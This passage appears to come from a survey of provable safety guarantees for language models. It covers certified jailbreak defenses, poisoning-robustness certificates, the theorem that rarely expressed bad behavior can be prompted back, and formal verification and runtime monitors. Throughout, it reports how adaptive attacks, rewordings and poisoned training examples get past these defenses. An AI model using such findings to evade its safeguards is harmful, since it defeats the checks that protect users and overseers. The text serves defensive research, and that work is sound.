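On the short prompts in the experiments, the DistilBERT filter took 0.3 seconds to protect against two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of the versions of a harmless message, independently of one another, 285 checks would reject 25% of harmless messages. In practice the errors were much rarer, partly because the researchers had trained the filter on shortened harmless prompts. It accepted about 98% of harmless messages even when protecting against blocks of up to 30 tokens.

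The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it, or a request that the filter misses in its plain form.

### Certificates by random changes

SmoothLLM, another defense from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. It relies on optimized attack strings being fragile. Its certificate, stated in full in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that an attack string always fails once k or more of its characters change.

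Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the attack, and each copy of the prompt has 24 characters changed at random. If eight changes to the attack string are enough to disable it, the attack fails on a single copy with a probability of about 86%, and on at least five of ten copies with a probability of 99.9%.

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that it fails. The attack success rate fell roughly exponentially as they changed more characters, but the fitted curves leveled off above zero. The assumption is also implausible because it implies that every other working attack string differs from the first in fewer than k places.

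They replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimate ε from data. With ε = 5%, the guarantee in the example is still 99.6%. But they measured ε on attacks that weren't optimized against the random changes, and their threat model excludes attackers who adapt to those changes. If someone found a string that survives 60% of such changes, the same formula would give a guarantee of only 24%. The certificate extrapolates from known attacks, and an adversary can make that evidence obsolete. A later paper, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), describes a method that tries to repair the text after disrupting it, and reports that the method also resists adaptive attacks.

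A guarantee against every change of up to r tokens is possible, but it is expensive. Suppose a detector sees many copies of a message, each with a random share s of its tokens, and a majority decides. If the attacker changes r tokens of a long message, a copy contains none of them with a probability of about

ρ = (1 − s)^r.

The attacker can influence only the remaining copies, so the share of votes for "harmful" falls by at most 1 − ρ. Even if every copy voted "harmful" before the attack, this bound guarantees that "harmful" keeps its majority only when ρ is above one half.

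| Changed tokens covered | Largest share of the text each copy may show |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use this argument and train a model to handle missing text. They report a guarantee against an average of 14.6 changed tokens with 70% of the text visible. Their own proof rules this out, because ρ is then only 0.3 even for a single changed token. Their measurements of how much accuracy falls when text is hidden are more informative. Accuracy on the MMLU exam was 66% with half of the tokens visible, 56% with 30% visible and 34% with 10% visible, where guessing would give 25%.

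*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far an attacker could lower a randomized detector's score in the worst case. For a GPT-4o detector that randomly replaced tokens, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For a Llama-3-8B detector, it covered 6.41 when the attacker could change only text added to the request.

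Chen and colleagues also attacked four non-random defenses on three models, with full knowledge of each defense. In 11 of the 12 combinations the model refused none of the 50 harmful requests, and in the other it refused one. With randomized defenses, models still refused 62% to 88% of requests, but Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of safety. Randomness makes successful attacks harder to find without showing that none exist, and 20 added tokens are enough to change what a request means. The real worst case lies between the certificate, which covers only a few added tokens, and the best attack so far.

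### A checker that never reads the prompt

Another way to limit an attacker is to keep their text away from part of the defense. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) does this for assistants with a narrow subject, such as tax advice. A second "guide" model, trained only on texts about that subject, gives each proposed answer y a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. The software accepts the answer only if the main model's probability for it is at most e^(k·length) times G(y), and it tries up to T times. Whatever the prompt, the chance of producing y is then at most

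T · e^(k·length) · G(y).

For a 20-token line of poetry with G(y) = 10^−40, k = 1 and T = 5, the bound is about 2 × 10^−31. The attacker can't influence G. But the bound covers only one particular answer, so it has to be summed over all the answers one wants to exclude. It also offers little protection against wrong tax advice written in ordinary tax language. A guide that can't see the question will also reject some good answers.

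### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also tamper with a model's training examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the training method and the data and can add, remove or alter up to k examples in any way. Attack size is therefore measured in examples, which is easier to interpret than a distance between texts.

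One defense divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token. An altered example can affect at most one model. In the worst case, that model's vote moves from the leading token to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. So k altered examples can't change the chosen token if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

This certifies stability, meaning that no token changes. Text often doesn't need such a strong guarantee. Suppose 11 of 20 models predict "You" as the first word of an answer and 9 predict "To". Changing two votes can reverse the result, but that probably doesn't matter. An attacker would have to take over eight models to make a third, harmful token win outright. Ghitu and Wicker use the term validity for a second property, that a specified harmful token or phrase can't appear.

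They tested both on three small models trained on human preferences, with the data split into 20 parts. The ranges below cover all three models. The stability ranges come from the best method they tested, and the validity ranges come from their basic method.

| Altered examples | Opening tokens that can't change | Tokens over which a given harmful reply stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 to 8.3 | 20 to 25 |
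| 5 | 3.2 to 4.5 | 18 to 22 |
| 9 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 8 to 9 |

Validity lasts much longer, but only for the harmful replies that someone has listed. A paraphrase needs its own certificate.

The list is easier to write for tool calls. With 50,000 training examples and 500 models, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5%, to turn the median call into a different valid one. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without this training. Running all 500 in sequence took 150 seconds per call, compared with 0.3 for a single model, though enough parallel hardware could remove the delay. Training only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster but reduced the median to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

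All the models start from the same pretrained base, so the certificate assumes that nobody has tampered with the base. Ghitu and Wicker also exclude attacks through the prompt. An ensemble trained on clean data may still do what a malicious user asks.

### Can any remaining behavior be prompted?

The best-known negative result is a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023). According to the theorem, if training makes an unwanted behavior rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back.

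They write the model's probabilities P for whole texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

α may be tiny, but it is above zero. A score from −1 to +1 measures how well a sentence behaves, and the bad component's expected score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. The components also have to remain distinguishable. On average, each further sentence written by P₋ must be more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by a factor of at least e^β. The theorem then says that a prompt of

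[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

sentences exists that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε.

The proof works like updating a belief. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favor of P₋ by about 148. After four sentences the odds are about 1 to 2, and after five they are 72 to 1, so the model then continues almost as P₋ would.

Known countermeasures only lengthen the prompt an adversary needs. Choosing the best of n answers adds ln(n)/β sentences, which is 1.4 for n = 1,000 in the example. A fixed instruction to behave well adds a number of sentences proportional to its length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the context and strengthen P₊, so the adversary has to write more in total.

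For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences. They found that β was about five times larger in a model trained with human feedback than in its counterpart without that training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to trigger. If the training lowered α from one in a thousand to one in a billion while raising β from 1 to 5, the prompt length would fall from eleven sentences to five.

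### What the theorem assumes

A popular version of the theorem, that anything with positive probability can be prompted, is too strong. A counterexample is a program that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence rude independently with a probability of one in a million, so rudeness has positive probability but no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply because the program has no component that is always rude. The weight α of such a component could be no larger than the probability that every sentence is rude, which is 10^−6 for one sentence, 10^−12 for two, and approaches zero as more sentences are added.

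Language models depend heavily on their prompts, so a lasting bad component is plausible. But nobody can extract such components from a real model, and Wolf and colleagues used separately trained stand-ins instead. The model they used, Llama 2, dates from 2023.

The requirement that β stay above a fixed value is also questionable. A good component might assign bad sentences a higher probability after several of them, perhaps because the text looks like a quotation. Each further sentence then provides less evidence. If the first contributes 5 to the exponent and each later one contributes half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 10, and odds that start at one in a billion never rise above about one in 45,000. Wolf and colleagues show that with a slower decline, the adversary only needs a longer prompt.

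They suggest that a limit on prompt length might serve as a guardrail. Their formula can't set that limit, because it gives a length sufficient for an attack, and shorter prompts may also work. Bhargava and colleagues needed only a few tokens to force a chosen next word.

The theorem is also limited to the text the model itself produces. If software outside the model makes an action impossible, the action's probability is zero and no prompt can raise it.

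### How barriers and steering fared

*TRACE* includes an outside test of the neural barrier that Hu and colleagues built to filter conversations. The test ran seven automated attacks against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 120 harmful goals and spreading each request over several turns. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time without a defense and 50.6% with the barrier.

Results varied widely around that average. Against two of the attacks, the barrier cut the success rate from 45.0% and 86.7% to 7.5%. Against two others, it only cut the rate from 90.8% to 85.8% and from 98.3% to 87.4%. The barrier's proof applies to a model of dialogue learned from a few kinds of attack, so one would expect the barrier to fail this way when new attacks don't resemble them. The test comes from researchers with a competing defense, against which attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average. They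 had trained that defense on five of the seven attacks, and the success rate for the other two was about 20%.

Tran and colleagues tested their hidden-state barriers against nine fixed attacks, which had also supplied training data, and against one attack that adapts to the defended model.

| Model | Fixed attacks, without and with barriers | Adaptive attack, without and with barriers |
|---|---|---|
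| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

Gemma had the best protection against the fixed attacks but the worst against the adaptive attack, so testing only fixed attacks would be misleading. The Gemma result also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Steering with a fixed vector changed the adaptive attack's success rate by no more than eight points on any of the four models, and on Ministral the rate rose.

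None of these results contradicts a theorem, because the proofs concern only the learned barriers.

### What an attacker cannot change

A guarantee still holds against an adversary if its proof covers everything the adversary can do and something the adversary cannot control enforces the limits the proof assumes. Several of the guarantees discussed so far meet both conditions, though they leave the adversary different options.

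| Guarantee | Does it hold against chosen text? | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The greenhouse target stays between 18 and 24 degrees | Yes | Pick the worst target in the range |
| The revision loop ends after T rounds | Yes | Waste all T rounds |
| The agent uses only permitted actions | Yes, if every action passes through the filter | Cause the worst permitted sequence |
| A capped activation or a classifier's score stays in range | Yes, at the point of enforcement | Find harmful text that satisfies the limit |
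| Erase-and-check detects a disguised request | Up to d added tokens | Add more, or reword the request |
| Drift stays near a fitted equilibrium | No | Send messages unlike those in the data |

Ordinary code enforces the limit for the greenhouse, the loop and the permitted actions. This code doesn't interpret text, so no wording can make it allow an exception.

The certified risk that Baheri and Wei calculate for tool calls also depends on the tools behaving as they did in the logs used to estimate their effects. An attacker who can change the files or servers behind a tool can make a permitted call do something that never appears in the logs. The calculated probability of harm might then be wrong, even though the system would still allow only the listed actions.

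## What can formal methods prove about a language model?

The risk that Baheri and Wei calculate for tool calls depends on assumptions about the tools. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and hardware, also depend on such assumptions. A proof can be free of errors and still be wrong about the real world if its assumptions are false.

### Proof assistants, model checkers and monitors

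Suppose an agent tidies a folder and must not delete more than five files. Engineers can check this rule with a proof assistant, a model checker or a runtime monitor.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write definitions, theorems and every step of a proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step. In the example, the deletion counter starts at zero, the software permits a deletion only while the counter is below five, and each deletion adds one. The counter therefore never exceeds five, however long the agent runs.

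A model checker tries every action from every state that a model can reach. A model consisting of the counter and a flag for whether the agent has halted has only 12 states. Abate notes that model checkers mostly deal with finite or countable sets of states, and that the number of states tends to grow very rapidly as models get larger. Adding 20 yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by about a million, and a language model has far too many possible contexts to check one by one. Engineers can also verify a simpler model if they have a proven limit on how far it differs from the detailed one. For example, if two models of a greenhouse never differ by more than half a degree, a proof that the simple one stays below 23.5 degrees shows that the detailed one stays below 24.

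A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates. It can block the sixth deletion or raise an alarm, but it checks only the current run, and a run without an alarm doesn't show that other runs would pass.

Proofs can cover some rules that no filter can enforce, such as Ray's example that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a function W that is never negative and that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step while a payment is waiting. Suppose each step brings the confirmation with a probability of 25%. W can be 4 while the payment is waiting and 0 once the confirmation arrives. The average next value is then 0.75 × 4 = 3, a drop of 1. Because W is never negative, it can't keep dropping like this forever, so the confirmation arrives with probability 1.

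Abate and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that obeys the rule with probability 1 yields a valid W. They confirmed this on a small grid world with the model checker PRISM. But the proof in the payment example depends on the 25%, so if the confirmation service can shut down for good, W is no longer a certificate and the payment may wait forever.

### The four links of a guarantee

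A guarantee about a real system needs a specification, a model of the world, a proof, and evidence that the model fits reality.

| Link | In the file example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | At most five deletions | The user needed those five files |
| World model | Files disappear only through the delete tool | Moving one file can overwrite another |
| Proof | The counter never exceeds five | A step in the argument is wrong |
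| Evidence of fit | Tests of the real tools | An update changes how a tool works |

Machine checking removes errors only from the proof. A proof assistant would have rejected the sign error in Nguyen and colleagues' stability proof for PID steering. It might have accepted Eslami and Yu's combined theorem, because a theorem can be correct even if its conditions almost never hold.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

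Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, show how an imperfect world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If each step has a 0.1% chance of failure (ε), the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is only about 37%. The proof also can't establish the value of ε, so someone has to justify it separately.

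### Certificates around a language model

The framework in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches Lean proofs to the calculations that other software performs on a language model's output, rather than trying to verify the model itself. A certificate is valid if Lean accepts it and it depends only on declared assumptions, which Koomullil sorts into four tiers. The second condition matters because an author can mark an unfinished step with "sorry", and Lean then treats the step as proved.

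| Tier | Example | Can further work remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own axioms | Three standard axioms | No, but they are the accepted basis for Lean proofs |
| Standard mathematics not yet connected to Lean's library | The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | Yes |
| Cryptography | Nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint | Koomullil expects so, but a formal description of the method wouldn't prove this |
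| Judgments by models or people | A model recognizes whether a document contradicts a claim | No |

Koomullil writes that "every certificate is conditional" on judgments of the last kind. Of the 46 statements that the Lean audit covers, 17 use no axioms, but this describes only how Lean checks them and doesn't show that their conditions are the right ones.

One certificate concerns answers based on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into claims, and another model rates how strongly the documents support or contradict each one. The software releases the answer only if the supported claims carry enough weight and the weight of the contradicted claims stays within a low limit. The lemma states that every released answer stays within that limit, which follows almost immediately from the release rule.

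Koomullil tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The software blocked all 264 answers with an inserted contradiction and, at its best setting, 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. A simple rule that used only the contradiction ratings blocked 97.7% of the contradictory answers and 4.4% of the unaltered ones, so the good result comes mostly from the model that rated the claims. Koomullil discloses having rewritten three of the test's six hypotheses after earlier runs.

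### An inequality that depends on the length of the text

Another certificate concerns embeddings. For a given text, someone lists rewordings that keep its meaning and edits that change it. Let R be the largest distance from the text's embedding to that of any listed rewording, and S the smallest distance to that of any listed edit. All the embeddings have length 1, so no listed rewording can change the text's similarity to any document by more than R. This bound always holds. Whether the embeddings also separate the two lists, meaning that

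S² − R² > 0,

has to be measured for each text. Koomullil did so in two preregistered tests, whose hypotheses were on record beforehand.

| | 209 short questions | 64 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality holds with text-embedding-3-large | 30% | 100% |
| Inequality holds with an open model, MPNet | 20% | 98% |
| Rewordings that change the top ten search results (text-embedding-3-large) | 81% | 63% |

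Koomullil explains the failures on short questions by the embeddings' sensitivity to wording, the same weakness that Frias found in the drift guard.

The result for paragraphs is surprisingly good, since one changed detail should matter less in a longer text. When the comparison included only full paraphrases and single changed details, the median gap S² − R² was 0.465, so in a typical case every edited paragraph had a cosine similarity of at most 0.77 to the original. In a different system, Frias measured a similarity of 0.96 after changing "withhold" to "administer". The paragraph edits probably changed more than one small detail, so the inequality may fail for a minimal edit.

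The inequality also doesn't ensure stable search results. It held for every paragraph with text-embedding-3-large, but 63% of the rewordings still changed the top ten results. R correctly bounds how much a similarity can change, but neighboring results often differ in similarity by much less than R.

### Combining certificates along a pipeline

Koomullil also gives a stability theorem for a whole pipeline. Each step has a gain g, the largest factor by which it can stretch a disturbance, and a margin m, below which it tolerates a disturbance. A disturbance of size ε reaches the second step with a size of at most g₁ε. Two steps together therefore tolerate any ε below

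min(m₁, m₂/g₁).

With g₁ = 2, m₁ = 0.5 and m₂ = 0.6, the limit is 0.3. A yes-or-no decision has a gain of zero because a disturbance smaller than its margin doesn't change the decision, and so doesn't affect later steps. Choosing the most probable token works the same way unless the top tokens are nearly tied.

The Lean code covers two steps but not yet the general case. The theorem also requires each step's margin to have the same unit as the disturbance reaching that step, but Koomullil's seven-step example combines an embedding distance of 0.12 with a margin of 50, apparently a number of paraphrases. For the original text, the certificate covers only the listed rewordings unless someone separately proves a limit on how much the embedding model can amplify a change in wording.

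### What rules on tool calls miss

Koomullil's certificates for agents include a condition that must hold before each tool call and another that must hold after it. Before a deletion, for example, the file must be more than 30 days old, belong to the user and be in a permitted folder. The check afterwards can detect that a tool didn't work correctly, but it can't restore a deleted file, so errors that can't be undone have to be caught by the check beforehand.

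Koomullil tested the rules with an agent that ran on GPT-5 in an isolated file system. Koomullil first planned to provoke unsafe actions with hostile instructions, but GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of the instructions, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of these actions, and the rules with certificates blocked 67%, well short of the 95% in the preregistered hypothesis.

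Six actions got through. One moved a recently changed file, because the rule for moving files had no condition on age. The other five were deletions within the permitted limit of five. Every action that passed satisfied every condition in the rules, so the theorem remained true.

Adding a condition would stop the recent file from being moved. The deletions are harder to prevent, because the rule counts files regardless of their value to the user, so a lower limit would also stop an agent from deleting five useless files. The software blocked none of six harmless but destructive actions, but with so few trials, the true rate of wrongful blocks could still be as high as 46%.

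### Testing a premise during operation

Most proofs assume that the world model matches the real system. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests part of that assumption while the system runs.

In their example, a robot moves toward a target in steps of 0.01 but slips back by the same distance 25% of the time, so its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average. The proof that the robot will arrive depends on this average decrease. The robot may slip more often on a steep slope, but a single slip doesn't show that the rate has risen, because the robot also slips when the average decrease holds.

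The monitor therefore bets against the premise. It starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake before each step. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips 25% of the time, the average factor is

0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1,

so the wealth doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A monitor that raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

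If the robot slips 50% of the time, it makes no progress on average, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If it slips 30% of the time, it would still arrive, but more slowly, and the wealth takes about 470 steps to reach 20, even with the best fixed stake. An alarm is evidence that a premise has failed, and that failure may or may not be dangerous.

Small failures were also hard to detect in the experiments. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's input by 5%, their three monitors detected the problem in 12 to 19 of 50 runs. At 20%, all three detected it in every run, typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations. In simulated control systems, a monitor that gave more weight to past observations from nearby states detected the problem in 84% of runs, compared with about 30% for the others. The weighting helped because some premises failed only in certain regions.

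These tests didn't include a language model. To use the method on one, someone would need a certificate, a state the monitor can read, and a limit on how far the certificate's value can fall between observations. The monitor also needs time to gather evidence, so it is better suited to detecting gradual changes than a single disastrous action.

### An error budget for released answers

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses similar bets to decide which answers a model may release. Its example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations.

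The model answers each question five times, and the agreement among its answers serves as a confidence score. The software keeps a separate account for each of 15 possible thresholds on that score. The account grows when an answer that clears the threshold passes the check, and shrinks when one fails. Once an account is large enough, the software certifies its threshold. It uses the most permissive certified threshold and releases no answers until it has certified at least one threshold.

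With a stake of 0.5, a passing answer multiplies the account by 1.025 and a failing one by 0.525. If the permitted error probability δ is 5%, an account has to reach about 490. How long this takes depends on how far the true failure rate is below the budget. The table assumes the best fixed stake that the method permits.

| True failure rate | Answers needed to certify a threshold for a 5% budget |
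|---|---|
| 2% | about 540 |
| 3% | about 1,300 |
| 4% | about 5,500 |
| 5% or more | at most a 1 in 490 chance of ever certifying it |

The theorem bounds the share of failures among N released answers, but doesn't guarantee that failures stay below 5% at every moment. The bound is 5%, plus an allowance for changing data, plus terms that shrink as N grows. The largest of these shrinking terms contains an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the term is about 22 percentage points after 100 answers and 2.3 after 10,000.

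The guarantee allows the data to change over time and the hospital to retrain the model between questions, as long as higher confidence still means a lower failure rate and the failure rate drifts by no more than an allowed amount within each period. If a new group of patients changes the failure rate faster than that, a certified threshold may no longer be safe.

The observed failure rate never exceeded the budget in 480 test streams, or in 160 streams that presented the questions in deliberately difficult orders across 16 settings. In nine of those settings, however, the software released no answers, although the abstract describes it as "non-refusing" in every one. The main results for the four medical question sets used a budget of 20%, not the hospital's 5%.

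The guarantee covers only what the automatic check tests. An answer with a correct dose for the wrong disease may pass. If the check is fast enough to run before release, the hospital can withhold every answer that fails it. The statistical method is useful when the check's results arrive after release.

### The guaranteed safe AI program

Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees for AI in general, including highly autonomous systems. They call a system guaranteed safe if it has a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification under the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges as the verifier uses more computation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification.

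They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs, as with a filter on tool calls.

The program can be more or less ambitious. Its world models range from black-box simulators, through expert-audited causal models, to models verified against the laws of physics. Its specifications range from people's general impressions, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything people might want. To handle human behavior, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviors and requiring safety under all of them. The greenhouse with clipped targets treats the language model the same way, since the proof holds for any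 target in the permitted range.

Open-ended tasks are much harder to specify. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

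### Is there a world model to verify against?

Dickson argues that no adequate world model exists for the threats that matter most. Predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, a leading project simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need detailed starting data, and Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, it isn't even clear whose minds the model should include, since anyone might repost a chatbot's answer.

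In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the biology required is "wildly past the state of the art". Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

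The reply about uncertainty is sound, but a bound that realistically allows for uncertainty may be too weak to use. The argument from capable AI is less convincing. An AI may plan well using knowledge that nobody can extract or audit, and it can correct its plan when something goes wrong, whereas a proof has to cover every case in advance. All approaches need assumptions, but stating an assumption doesn't provide evidence for it.

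In a reply published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that the proposals often concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can produce certain known pathogens. The objection holds for known pathogens, because software can compare an order with a list without simulating a human body. Such a check doesn't cover a new virus that isn't on the list, just as Ghitu and Wicker's certificates don't cover a harmful reply that nobody has listed.

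### What cheaper proofs change

As of 2026, the results closest to the program's definition concern small, closed settings. Prinos and colleagues use attack graphs as the world model for their Lean proof about network defense. Koomullil's rules for file operations use a simple model of a file system. In both cases, people wrote limited specifications by hand.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected progress in AI to make proofs easier, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs even in research mathematics. The systems don't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks the result. Abate describes a similar method for certificates, in which a neural network learns a candidate function from samples and a solver then checks the required conditions against the full model. Giacobbe and colleagues report using ChatGPT to suggest proof arguments and to look for gaps and counterexamples.

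Koomullil reports that Lean typically checks a certificate in less than a tenth of a second. Producing one can take far more work, because other models may first have to split an answer into claims, compare each with the documents, or answer the question several times. More efficient proofs won't reduce that work. Koomullil estimates that the most demanding setups use 5 to 20 times the resources of an ordinary answer.

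People also still have to read the theorem to check that it states what they wanted, since an AI could prove an easier one. AI can help write world models too, but tests then have to show that the models fit reality. Dickson expects AI to become useful for such modeling only when it is too late to help with safety, and progress in proofs doesn't settle whether that is right. For a payment system, where software can read the balances and the rules are simple, proofs that take little work to produce could soon cover much more than they do now. For medical advice, we lack a usable definition of harm and a model of what the patient will do with the advice.
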